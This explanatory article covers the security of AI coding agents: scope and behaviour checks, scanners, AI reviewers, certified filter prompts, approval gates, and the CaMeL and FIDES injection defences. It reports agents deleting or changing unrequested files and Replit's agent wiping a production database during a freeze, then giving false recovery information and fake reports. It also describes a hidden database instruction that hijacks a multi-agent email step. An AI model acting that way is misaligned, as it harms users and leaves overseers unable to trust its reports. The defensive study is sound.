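Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reported 74 confirmed cases in April 2026, after the team scanned more than 43,000 security advisories. The project's own page, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, lists 78 cases, with coverage up to 24 March 2026. It rates 43 of them critical or high in severity.

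These counts are a minimum, because the method depends on signatures that anyone can remove. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, gives the example of the AI agent OpenClaw in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories and appears to be largely AI-written, but most traces of AI are gone, and the team could confidently link only about 20 cases to AI. Zhao estimates that the true total is 5 to 10 times the number detected, which would be roughly 370 to 740 cases. However, the estimate extrapolates from projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

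Dividing 74 by 43,000 does not give AI's share of vulnerabilities, because only about a quarter of the advisories had a fix the team could trace, and a commit without a signature may still contain AI-written code. Missing checks are also hard to trace. A fix that only adds a check changes no existing line, so there is no obvious faulty line to trace in the history.

The trend is also difficult to interpret. The project found 18 cases from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026. AI tools may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more, and the number of cases depends on how many tools leave a signature. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, which Georgia Tech attributes partly to their clear signatures. A tool that leaves no signature would appear to have caused no cases. Other research has the same limitation. For example, *Understanding the (In)Security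 of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) finds its applications through marks such as "Generated with Claude Code".

The Georgia Tech team is working on models that recognize AI-written code by its style, such as how it names variables and handles errors. This could uncover cases without signatures, but it will be less reliable where people have edited the code or models have copied the project's style. For its own programs, a company can more simply record AI use as it happens. The company that He and colleagues studied labels its AI-written pull requests and logs who used which tool. Those records are private, so people who use open-source software still depend on whatever signatures its developers left in place.

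## Which checks catch an unsafe change before it is accepted?

Each check compares a change with something different, so each finds different flaws. The most direct way to check whether a change removed a protection is to run the old and new versions on inputs the program must refuse, but someone has to think of the right inputs. Security instructions and scanners reduce the number of common weaknesses. A second model can find problems that no scanner has a rule for, but it misses many.

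| Check | What it compares | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The changed files and functions with those the user named | Edits outside the job | Flaws inside the permitted code |
| Behaviour | The old and new versions on the same inputs | A refusal that has disappeared | Inputs nobody tried, and flaws in both versions |
| Scanner | The code with known patterns of weakness | Dangerous calls, outdated packages | Missing rules about who may do what |
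| Second model | The change with the request and the project's rules | Missing checks, faulty logic | Flaws that the reviewing model also overlooks |
| Prompt comparison | The user's wording with the rewritten version | Dropped or altered conditions | Flaws that arise later, in the code |

### Did the agent change only what the user asked for?

A scope check can be simple. In the framework upgrade described earlier, the developer had ruled out changes to the login module. A script enforcing that rule could have held the edit to `login.py` for the developer to review, without analysing the code. The script has to store the rule outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove it.

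The same script would have passed the caching edit that exposed customers' invoices, because that edit was in the function the developer wanted to speed up. It would also stop some legitimate work, such as renaming a function, which requires updating every file that calls it. Comparing functions instead of whole files is more precise, but the user still has to approve the extra changes that the task requires.

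How often agents exceed their task depends on the task and on what counts as exceeding it. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, built a benchmark of about 7,400 small jobs from 115 real projects and compared the files before and after each run. These are the results for the agent OpenHands with three models from 2025:

| Model | Writing a function: changed an unrelated file | Managing files: changed an unrelated file | Managing files: deleted a file without being asked |
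|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2% | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-Coder-30B | 0.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |

The deletion rates are high partly because some jobs asked for a deletion, and an agent could choose the wrong file. Other jobs asked the agent to move a function to another file. Across the file-management jobs, OpenHands altered the function's code or description in 19% to 38% of cases, which fits the earlier account of models retyping code that a person would cut and paste. The paper's finding that agents modified users' input in 50.5% of cases is less alarming than it sounds, because it comes from jobs where the agent had to write a function and counts only changes to the written description inside that function.

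Do and colleagues argue that better prompts alone won't stop agents from misbehaving, because the agents misuse their tools. When they added purpose-built tools and guidelines, the average rate of misbehaviour fell by 52% for the agent smolagents and 32% for OpenHands.

Tests can also underestimate the problem when their prompts state what the agent is allowed to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and looked for actions that nobody had requested, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but took them in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's coding agent exceeded their tasks in this experiment much more often than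 OpenHands, which asked before continuing.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real developer sessions and found two recurring forms of the same behaviour. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, and others expanded a narrow task by adding infrastructure the developer had not requested. The paper reports that overreach made up 10.2%, apparently of the episodes in which an agent went wrong and not of all sessions.

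#### Large patches and unneeded code

A patch can be large without going beyond the task. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub's Copilot agent. They removed one block of changes at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but most of the extra edits added tests or documentation. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. The result reversed when the researchers also counted a block as needed if removing it changed the program in the same way as the developer's patch. Under that definition, the agents' share of unneeded blocks was 4.5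 percentage points higher than the developers'.

Goel and colleagues tried deleting unneeded code automatically, using the project's tests and the agent's own tests to identify it. The method found 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the shortened patches no longer solved the task. The method could also make a program less secure. If no test sends a forbidden request, the tests still pass without the check that refuses it, so the method would delete that check.

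### Does the program still refuse what it refused before?

A behaviour check runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and lists the differences. Suppose that a shop saves customers' files with this function:

```python
UPLOADS = Path("/srv/shop/uploads")

def save_upload(name, data):
    target = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(UPLOADS):
        raise ValueError("Invalid file name")
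    target.write_bytes(data)
```

The function works out the full path and refuses any file that would land outside the uploads folder. But it fails if a customer uploads `orders/receipt.pdf` and there is no `orders` folder yet. The developer asks an agent to create missing folders, and the agent makes this edit:

```diff
  def save_upload(name, data):
-     target = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
-     if not target.is_relative_to(UPLOADS):
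-         raise ValueError("Invalid file name")
+     target = UPLOADS / name
+     target.parent.mkdir(parents=True, exist_ok=True)
      target.write_bytes(data)
```

Running both versions on four file names, in a disposable copy of the system, gives these results:

| File name | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| `receipt.pdf` | Saved | Saved |
| `summer photo.jpg` | Saved | Saved |
| `orders/receipt.pdf` | Error: no such folder | Saved in a new folder |
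| `../settings.ini` | Refused | Overwrites the shop's settings |

Ordinary tests would cover the first three names, and the new version passes all of them. Only a test using the final name would show that the check is gone.

The comparison does not show which differences are acceptable. In each of the last two rows, a failure has become a success, but the developer asked for only one of these changes. A useful rule is to require approval whenever the new version accepts something the old one deliberately refused. Here, deliberate refusals are easy to tell from other failures because the old function raises its own "Invalid file name" error for them.

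This kind of comparison misses some flaws. If the old version also accepted `../settings.ini`, the results would match. The earlier invoice fault appears only if the test sends two requests in the right order, and weaker password hashing doesn't change the result of a login. A new feature has no old version to compare with.

A model can help by suggesting inputs for testing the changed code. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write calls to the changed code without seeing the tests or the developer's patch, and ran the calls with and without each unneeded block. Of the blocks tested, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or suppressing an error. The project's tests had missed these differences, passing with or without the blocks. Goel and colleagues did not assess whether the differences were security flaws.

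The agents' own tests were also fairly useful. When the researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into the patched code, tests that the agents had added caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. The agents' tests caught only 31% of the bugs in the unneeded code, so code that nobody asked for may also be the least tested.

#### Proof for every input

Formal verification can replace a sample of inputs with a proof about all of them. A tool translates both versions of the function into logic, and a program called a solver searches for an input *x* where

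old(*x*) ≠ new(*x*)

If the solver finds an input on which the two versions behave differently, the developer has a concrete example of the difference. If it proves that no such input exists, the versions are equivalent, provided the translation describes them accurately.

Equivalence checking suits small, self-contained functions whose behaviour should not change, such as a faster version of a calculation or a cryptographic routine. Loops are harder because the tool needs either a limit on the number of iterations or a proof that covers any number. Code that uses a database, a network or a file system is harder still because someone has to describe those systems in logic too. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

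Equivalence is also the wrong goal when the edit is supposed to change the code's behavior. For the upload function, a developer would instead try to prove something narrower, that the new version refuses every file name the old one refused as invalid. Even that proof requires an accurate description of how the operating system interprets paths. And a proof that two versions are equivalent does not show whether the original was secure.

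### Do security instructions help?

A security instruction takes effect before there is any code to check. Andročec's experiment on 400 web applications, introduced earlier, is the largest controlled test of such an instruction with coding agents. Half of the prompts included a paragraph of security requirements, such as placeholders in database queries, strong password hashing, secure cookies, and rules that limit users to their own data. The applications were written in JavaScript, Python or PHP and ranged from single-purpose tools to platforms with several types of user.

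Every application went through the same scanners. Some examined the code and its packages, while others sent requests to the running program. After the removal of 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained:

| | Plain specification | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.04 | 13.84 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
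| Serious warnings about packages | 198 | 344 |
| Packages declared per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages declared per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement came from standard settings, such as security headers, cookie options and less revealing error messages. This may be why the paragraph appeared to help simple applications more (a reduction of about 40%) than complex ones (26% to 30%), although the difference is uncertain. A complex application has more logic of its own, which a general list of settings does little to protect.

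Package warnings increased because the agents often treated the requirements as features to build. Among JavaScript applications that had no users or accounts, 36 of 38 declared a login or session package when the paragraph was present, compared with 17 of 38 without it. All the additional warnings in the applications with the paragraph came from three packages: `connect-sqlite3`, `bcrypt` and `sqlite3`. Twelve applications met the same requirements using only alternatives such as `bcryptjs` and had no serious package warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three packages averaged 5.1. Naming the packages in the prompt might therefore avoid most of the additional warnings, but this idea was an afterthought in the analysis and nobody has tested it.

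The agents were installing more packages but not riskier ones in general, since the number of warnings per declared package did not rise. All the serious package warnings came from JavaScript, because the Python tool did not rate severity and the PHP applications had no package scan.

The findings are scanner reports, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them. The security paragraph also made the prompt longer and the applications larger, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of its security content. Most importantly, the agents built their applications from scratch, while an agent that edits an existing program inherits its settings. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on existing projects, security reminders barely helped.

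Earlier results are mixed. In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) found that adding a security-focused sentence before the request reduced flagged weaknesses by up to 56% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Andročec also reviews a study by Kharma and colleagues, in which security prompts changed the types of flaw but did not significantly reduce their number. On BaxBench, a set of web server coding tasks, a general security reminder helped reasoning models but not others. Most of these studies used short pieces of code and models that are now old.

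### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

A developer can also train a model further on secure examples, which is called fine-tuning. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, compared this with three ways of prompting. Five models completed ten pieces of code in each of four languages, and each piece invited a well-known weakness. The researchers added up the severity of all the weaknesses found and measured how far each method reduced the total:

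| Method | Average reduction, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Show the model insecure code and tell it not to write the same | 8.5% to 34% |
| List security practices to follow | 40% to 50% |
| Have the model write its own security prompt first | 53% to 69% |
| Fine-tune the model on secure examples | 76% to 83% |

Fine-tuning clearly gave the best results in the test, but the researchers had trained the models on secure solutions to the same ten exercises they used to test them. The results therefore show that a model can learn secure answers to familiar exercises, but are weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, has no fine-tuning result because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it at the time.

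None of the methods removed every weakness, and some introduced new ones. Code that a model added to clean up user input often had input-validation flaws. Showing models insecure examples increased the number of JavaScript samples with a weakness by 5.6% on average. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggest that the examples may have reinforced the patterns they were meant to prevent. A repair therefore needs the same checks as the original edit.

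### Giving the scanner's findings back to the model

A scanner's report is more specific than a general reminder, because it names the problem. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, took 1,126 requests from real ChatGPT conversations and gave them to five newer models in four forms:

- the original request
- the request with an instruction to act as a security researcher
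- the request with a warning that the code had a security issue
- the request with a list of issues that the scanner OpenGrep had reported

Researchers rated each weakness in the new code 5, 3 or 1 for high, medium or low severity, then averaged the ratings. The scanner's list gave the lowest average for most models and the most consistent improvement overall. With that list, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored 1.57. The highest score in the study was 2.28, for a Qwen model with the original request. Telling a model to act as a security researcher did not reliably help.

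These scores measure the average severity of the weaknesses, not their number. If a program has one serious flaw scored 5 and a model adds nine minor flaws scored 1 each, the average falls to 1.4, although the program is now worse. The researchers also found no statistically significant difference between the scanner's list and the original request when they compared the two directly. OpenGrep both supplied the list and measured the result, so flaws outside its rules would not count.

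The method is still worth trying during an edit, because scanning uses few resources and a precise report gives the agent a specific problem to fix. Afterwards, the developer should rerun the functional and behaviour checks, and preferably run a different scanner, in case the agent changed the code only enough to avoid the first scanner's rule.

### Can a second model review the change?

AI reviewers already examine most pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied. Unlike a scanner, an AI reviewer can read the user's request and the project's rules alongside the diff. Given the rule that only staff may issue refunds, it could flag a new refund function that never checks the user's role.

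The available measurements suggest that a model reviewing the change would also miss a lot. Bruni and colleagues had GPT models criticize and then improve their own code. The models found and repaired between 41.9% and 68.7% of the weaknesses that two scanners had detected, so at best nearly a third remained. 1Password's grading models missed 90% of the patches that repeated the bug in the flawed Linux fix when they used that fix as the reference answer, which shows how much a reviewer depends on what it compares the code with.

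Reviewers who get too many false alarms will stop reading them. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to find unneeded code in their own patches, the agents missed 64% of it, and about a third of the code they flagged was needed. The test did not cover vulnerabilities, so its error rates may not apply to a security review.

Most of these reviewers were also checking their own work, or work by the same models. A model from another company may miss different flaws. If two reviewers each miss 40% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 16%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second catches nothing new. Real pairs probably fall in between, and a team can find out where by planting known flaws in test patches and recording which ones each reviewer catches. The test should also include safe patches, to measure false alarms.

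An AI reviewer's instructions affect what it catches. Sumner's AI reviewers received only the diff and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Showing them only the diff prevents the author's explanation from influencing the review, but it also hides the user's restrictions from them. A reviewer meant to catch a broken restriction needs the user's original request, not a rewritten prompt or a summary.

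### Does the rewritten prompt still mean the same thing?

If software rewrites a request, the simplest check is to show the user both versions and ask for consent before the agent starts. DALL-E 3's `revised_prompt` field arrived with the finished image, which is too late when an agent can delete files. For the product manuals example, the comparison could look like this:

| Original request | Rewritten request | Status |
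|---|---|---|
| Add a page where visitors can download product manuals | Create a download page for product manuals | Kept |
| Accept the file name only if it is in our list | | Missing |
| | Show a friendly error message if the file does not exist | Added |

A missing rule is much easier to see when the original and revised texts are matched condition by condition than when they are shown as two paragraphs side by side. Software can use a model to match the parts, but the model may wrongly mark a weakened condition as kept, so the user should see the exact words of both versions. A cautious product could also send the agent the original request along with the revision, so that the agent still receives any rule the revision omits.

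People who approve dozens of harmless revisions are likely to stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask for consent only when a revision removes or changes a condition, or adds an action such as deleting or sending something.

### A statistical test for a revised safety filter

A company that rewrites a prompt it will use thousands of times can first test the new version on many examples. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for safety filters, each of which is an ordinary language model with a system prompt that tells it to block or allow an input. The method accepts a revised prompt only if there is good statistical evidence that the filter misses no more than a chosen share of attacks.

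In its simpler form, the method has five steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into three groups, for rewriting, certification and a final test.
2. Use the first group to generate 20 candidate prompts.
3. Run each candidate on the attacks in the second group, count the misses, and calculate an upper limit for the true miss rate.
4. Reject every candidate whose upper limit is above the company's target. If none is left, accept no prompt.
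5. From the rest, choose the prompt that allows the most harmless inputs through.

The second group has to be separate because the rewriting model may fit the prompt to the examples it was given. Testing on those examples could then overstate how well the prompt works on new ones.

#### What 300 tests without a miss can show

Suppose that a filter blocks all of 300 independently chosen attacks. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

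(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. One miss in the 300 trials would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

Testing several prompts makes it more likely that one of them passes by luck, so the method divides the permitted chance of error among them. With 20 candidates, each is allowed a 0.25% chance (5% / 20), and the limit for a prompt with no misses rises from 1% to about 2%. The company would then need about 600 attacks without a miss to keep the limit at 1%.

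#### Results and limits of the method

The second form of the method uses the certification results to guide further rewriting, which could reveal too much about the reserved examples. To limit this, it tests each new prompt on the rewriting data first and uses the reserved data only if the prompt does well enough. The search then receives only a restricted answer, and it must stop once it has used up a fixed allowance.

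Jawad and colleagues tested both forms on two sets of prompt-injection attacks, with two models and three targets. Every prompt that the methods accepted stayed within its target on the final test data. The simpler form found no acceptable prompt in four of the 12 settings, while the form with feedback found one in all 12. These are results for gpt-5.4-mini on attacks hidden in otherwise harmless documents:

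| Filter prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before rewriting | 38% | 7% |
| Rewritten for the best average score (a method called GEPA) | 40% | 5% |
| Certified, target 30% | 18% | 11% |
| Certified, target 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Certified, target 10% | 1% | 22% |

The usual rewriting let more harmless inputs through but missed slightly more attacks. Certification prevents that increase in missed attacks, but a strict target blocks more legitimate users. The targets in these tests were also fairly loose, and a company may not want a filter that could miss one attack in ten.

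The guarantee holds only for new inputs drawn from the same mix as the test examples, with the same model. It does not cover an attacker who studies the filter and tries new wording until something gets through. The researchers tested this separately, allowing up to 100 attempts per attack with GPT-4o-mini as the filter, and the results were encouraging. The prompt certified at 10% missed at most 7%, while the GEPA prompt missed about 80%.

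The method also requires a clear definition of an error and many labelled examples. A safety filter meets both requirements, because each input is either an attack or not. When a model rewrites a single request from a user, there is no such definition or set of examples, so the user still has to read the rewritten request.

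## Which limits still hold when an unsafe change gets through?

A limit still holds if software outside the model enforces it. A database that doesn't let the agent's account delete records blocks the deletion even if the model has lost the user's instruction, misread it or followed an attacker's text. These limits don't make the code itself safer, and they slow work, interrupt it or leave tasks unfinished.

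### Asking for approval and requiring it

"Ask before deleting" works only if the model receives the sentence and follows it. Yue's agent deleted her email although she had told it to wait, and in Wang and colleagues' tests some agents broke the rule even after a reminder. A deletion tool can enforce the same rule in code:

```python
def delete_emails(email_ids, approval_id):
    approval = approvals.take(approval_id)
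    if approval is None or approval.email_ids != email_ids:
        raise Forbidden()
    mailbox.delete(email_ids)
```

The user creates an approval by clicking a button on a page that lists the exact emails. The agent can request an approval but can't create one, because it has no permission to write to the place where the program stores approvals. The `take` function removes each approval as it returns it, so the agent can't use the same one twice. If a summary drops the instruction to ask first, the agent may call `take` before the user has approved the emails, but it only gets an error.

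The protection fails if the agent has another way to delete email, such as the mailbox password or a command line on a computer where the user is logged in. It also fails if a coding agent can edit this function or the approval page.

Approval also depends on the person giving it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) warn of "confirmation fatigue" in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* but don't measure it. To avoid it, the tool should ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, just as a prompt rewriter should ask only about changes that matter.

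### What each limit contains

| Limit | Harm it contains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access rights | Changes outside the agent's own permissions | Some legitimate tasks fail until someone grants more access |
| Isolated test environment | Damage from commands the agent runs while working | Missing services and packages |
| Separate production data | Loss of customers' records during development | Some faults appear only with real data |
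| Approved packages in fixed versions | Installation of invented or altered packages | New packages and security updates have to wait |
| Gradual release with rollback | The number of users who receive a faulty version | Slower releases, including urgent repairs |
| Protected log | Time lost in finding out which step caused the harm | Storage, and more sensitive text to protect |

#### Access rights and isolation

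An agent that runs under a developer's login has all of that developer's rights. A separate account can have far fewer. Suppose that an agent has to find out why a shop's order page is slow. In the database system PostgreSQL, an administrator could create this account for it:

```sql
CREATE ROLE coding_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, products TO coding_agent;
```

The account has read-only access to two tables. It can still read every order, so the agent could leak that data if it can also send it out.

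An isolated environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, gives the agent a disposable copy of the project and no connection to the company's other systems. This limits what the agent can do during the job, but not what the finished code does later. The caching edit that exposed customers' invoices would have worked in isolation and then caused the same leak in the real shop. Isolation can also contribute to a flaw, as in the earlier password example, where the agent switched to a weaker hash because it couldn't install the Argon2 library in its test environment.

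#### Packages

A lock file records the exact version of every package a program uses, usually with a hash of the package's contents, and the installer can refuse anything that doesn't match. A company can also run its own registry that holds only packages it has approved. This stops an agent from installing a package whose name it invented, even if an attacker has registered that name, as long as the agent can't edit the approved list or install from elsewhere.

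Pinned package versions also keep old flaws in place until somebody updates them. The queue of packages awaiting approval may be long, especially if the prompt includes security requirements, which led Andročec's agents to declare more packages.

#### Gradual release and rollback

Suppose a shop with 200,000 customers releases each change to 1% of them first. If the new version crashes at checkout, it affects about 2,000 customers before the team rolls it back. A missing ownership check causes no crash, so the team would probably see nothing wrong and release the change to everyone. Rolling back the code also can't retrieve data that somebody has already copied, and recovering deleted records requires a backup.

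#### Logs

A log can keep the original and rewritten prompts, the summaries and the patches, as suggested earlier, along with the agent's tool calls. The agent must not be able to alter it. One way to reveal tampering is to give each record a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *record*ᵢ)

Here H is a function such as SHA-256. If somebody changes the third record, the hashes of that record and every later one no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company has to keep a copy of the latest one on a system that the intruder can't write to. Prompts and tool outputs may contain passwords or personal data, so the company also has to restrict access to the log.

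### How Replit's agent deleted a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to an account SaaStr later published.

SaaStr had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times not to change anything, including 11 warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept making changes. The agent also had direct access to the production database during development. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the preview and development versions of its app might share a database. It also says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

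The agent then gave Lemkin false information about recovery. In posts from 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that he had been told a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He then wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the deletion as happening "without warning or rollback", which Lemkin's posts contradict. SaaStr blames the false information partly on the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation.

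Lemkin already had reason to doubt the agent's statements. TechTarget quotes a 17 July post in which he complained that it was hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports. The Stack was too dismissive in calling the affair a storm in a teacup, because the agent had deleted live data during a freeze. But it also criticized Lemkin for believing what the agent told him about rollback, and people should indeed test their backups rather than rely on an agent's description of them.

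Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he announced separate development and production databases, a planning mode in which the agent can't change code, and a refund for Lemkin. He also noted that Replit already had backups, which users could restore with one click.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It can usually view production data, but only through a read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, and Replit applies those changes to production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy, and asks for approval.

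The separation prevents the agent from deleting production data directly, but a user who approves a change carelessly can still delete some of it. Suppose the agent renames a column from `phone` to `mobile`. A comparison of the two databases shows that one column has disappeared and another has appeared, so Replit asks the user whether this is a rename. If the user doesn't confirm that it is, publishing drops the data in the old column.

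SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a code freeze, because the freeze depends on the user staying in that mode. A firmer freeze would remove the agent's permission to write to the project until a person restored it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from commands

Narrow access rights are less useful when an attacker's text leads an agent to misuse a permission it needs. An agent that has to send email can also send it to the wrong person. CaMeL, a system introduced in 2025, addresses this by choosing the agent's actions before any model has read the untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

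1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that calls them.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the tools' results in variables, which the planning model never sees, and records where each value came from.
3. If the job involves reading a text, for example to summarize it, a second model does that. This model has no access to tools that take sensitive actions.
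4. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check a security policy, such as a rule against sending private data to outsiders.

Placeholders in a database query also fix the structure before the outside text arrives. If a web page contains "email this file to me", the second model may write a misleading summary, but it can't add a step to the program that sends an email. Untrusted text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs. The interpreter's tracking also has gaps, and can leave a value marked as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition.

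#### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment. A coordinating agent passes parts of each task to four specialized agents. The last column is for multi-CaMeL, their own extension of the system:

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
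| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

On average, ordinary CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points. Most failures happened because the planning model had to write the whole program in advance. A CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in that program, so it can't try something else after an unexpected result, as an ordinary agent can. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output beforehand, because the planning model can't see the output.

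The paper suggests that more capable models handle these constraints better, but the trend is uneven. Fable 5 lost 21.4 points with ordinary CaMeL, while the older GPT-4.1 lost 16.9. These losses are for CaMeL without security policies, which could block more actions.

#### When one agent passes text to another

Protecting each agent separately leaves the interactions between them unprotected. In one of the paper's tests, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent read the applicants from a database, a coordinating agent had them summarized, and a third sent the message. All three used CaMeL, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

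The first two agents kept to their programs. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Its planning model read the hidden sentence and added the email. Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by sending instructions and data separately:

```python
# Ordinary CaMeL
notify_agent(f"Send this summary to Julie: {summary}")

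# Multi-CaMeL
notify_agent("Send the summary to Julie.",
             variables={"summary": summary})
```

In the second version, the third agent's planning model receives only the fixed sentence. The interpreter enforces this by rejecting any instruction that contains text from a tool.

The researchers also ran 949 attack attempts per model on a version of the security benchmark AgentDojo. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0% with multi-CaMeL. But GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks it completed on the same benchmark from 86.6% to 66.0%. On these results alone, a company using GPT-5.5 with multi-CaMeL would lose a lot of useful work with no measured gain in security. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the model may do better.

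#### Tracking labels instead of hiding everything

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the planning model more freedom. It labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted and who may read it, and carries the labels along when the agent combines data. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may receive a text based on both:

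{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

FIDES uses a policy that blocks consequential actions, such as sending email to an outside address, once untrusted text has entered the planning model's context. It avoids some of these blocks by keeping untrusted results in variables outside that context. A separate model can extract limited information from the variables in a fixed format.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded again, and the added components reduced completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. This drop is much smaller than CaMeL's on AssetOpsBench, but the tests used different tasks and older models, so the figures don't show which system causes the smaller drop.

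#### A lost restriction is still lost

Neither design preserves a user's restriction through a summary. If compaction has removed "Do not change the login module", the planning model can write a program that edits `login.py`, and CaMeL will run it. The separation doesn't block the edit because no untrusted text has interfered. Costa and colleagues also point out that a model can cause similar harm by misreading a request, even when all the data is trusted.

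An agent can also drop a restriction while following its plan exactly. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The coordinating agent had written its program in advance, so it continued with the wrong data. To enforce a restriction, the developer has to write it as a policy that the interpreter checks, such as one that refuses every change to `login.py`.

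### Guardrails that a model writes and revises

People usually write these policies, but a model can write them too, and then the protection itself may contain flaws. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which a model writes a small Python function whenever it encounters a new risk. The function checks the user's request and the agent's planned action, and returns True if it detects danger. Another step merges it with similar existing functions so that the collection improves over time.

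The prompt contained instructions to avoid ten types of weakness, such as command injection and writing sensitive data to logs. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, an average of more than 20% of the new tools still contained at least one of these weaknesses. A flaw in one tool can spread because EVOLVE reused existing tools more than half the time.

EVOLVE therefore has a model audit each tool before adding it to the collection. If the auditor finds a weakness, it repairs the tool and checks it again, up to three times, and EVOLVE discards any tool that still fails. The auditor is itself an LLM, so the researchers asked four security specialists to inspect random samples without seeing its verdicts:

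| Benchmark | Vulnerable before repair | Vulnerable after repair |
|---|---|---|
| RJudge | 32 of 120 | 10 of 120 |
| ASSEBench | 29 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
| AgentHarm | 25 of 120 | 7 of 120 |

Auditing reduced the overall rate from 24% to 7%. The auditor had missed 6 of the 26 vulnerable tools that the specialists found after repair. It had flagged the other 20, so EVOLVE may have discarded some of them before use.

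The specialists checked the tools' code for weaknesses but did not look for dangerous actions that the tools would allow. One published example searches the planned action for phrases such as "bypass security", which an agent could avoid by describing the same action in other words. In a test with GPT-4o, the collected tools raised the accuracy of safety judgments from 62.7% to 78.2%, mostly by reducing false alarms. The test reused the 252 cases that had produced the tools, so accuracy on new cases may be lower. About a quarter of the alarms were still false, and each judgment took an average of 3.24 model calls instead of one.

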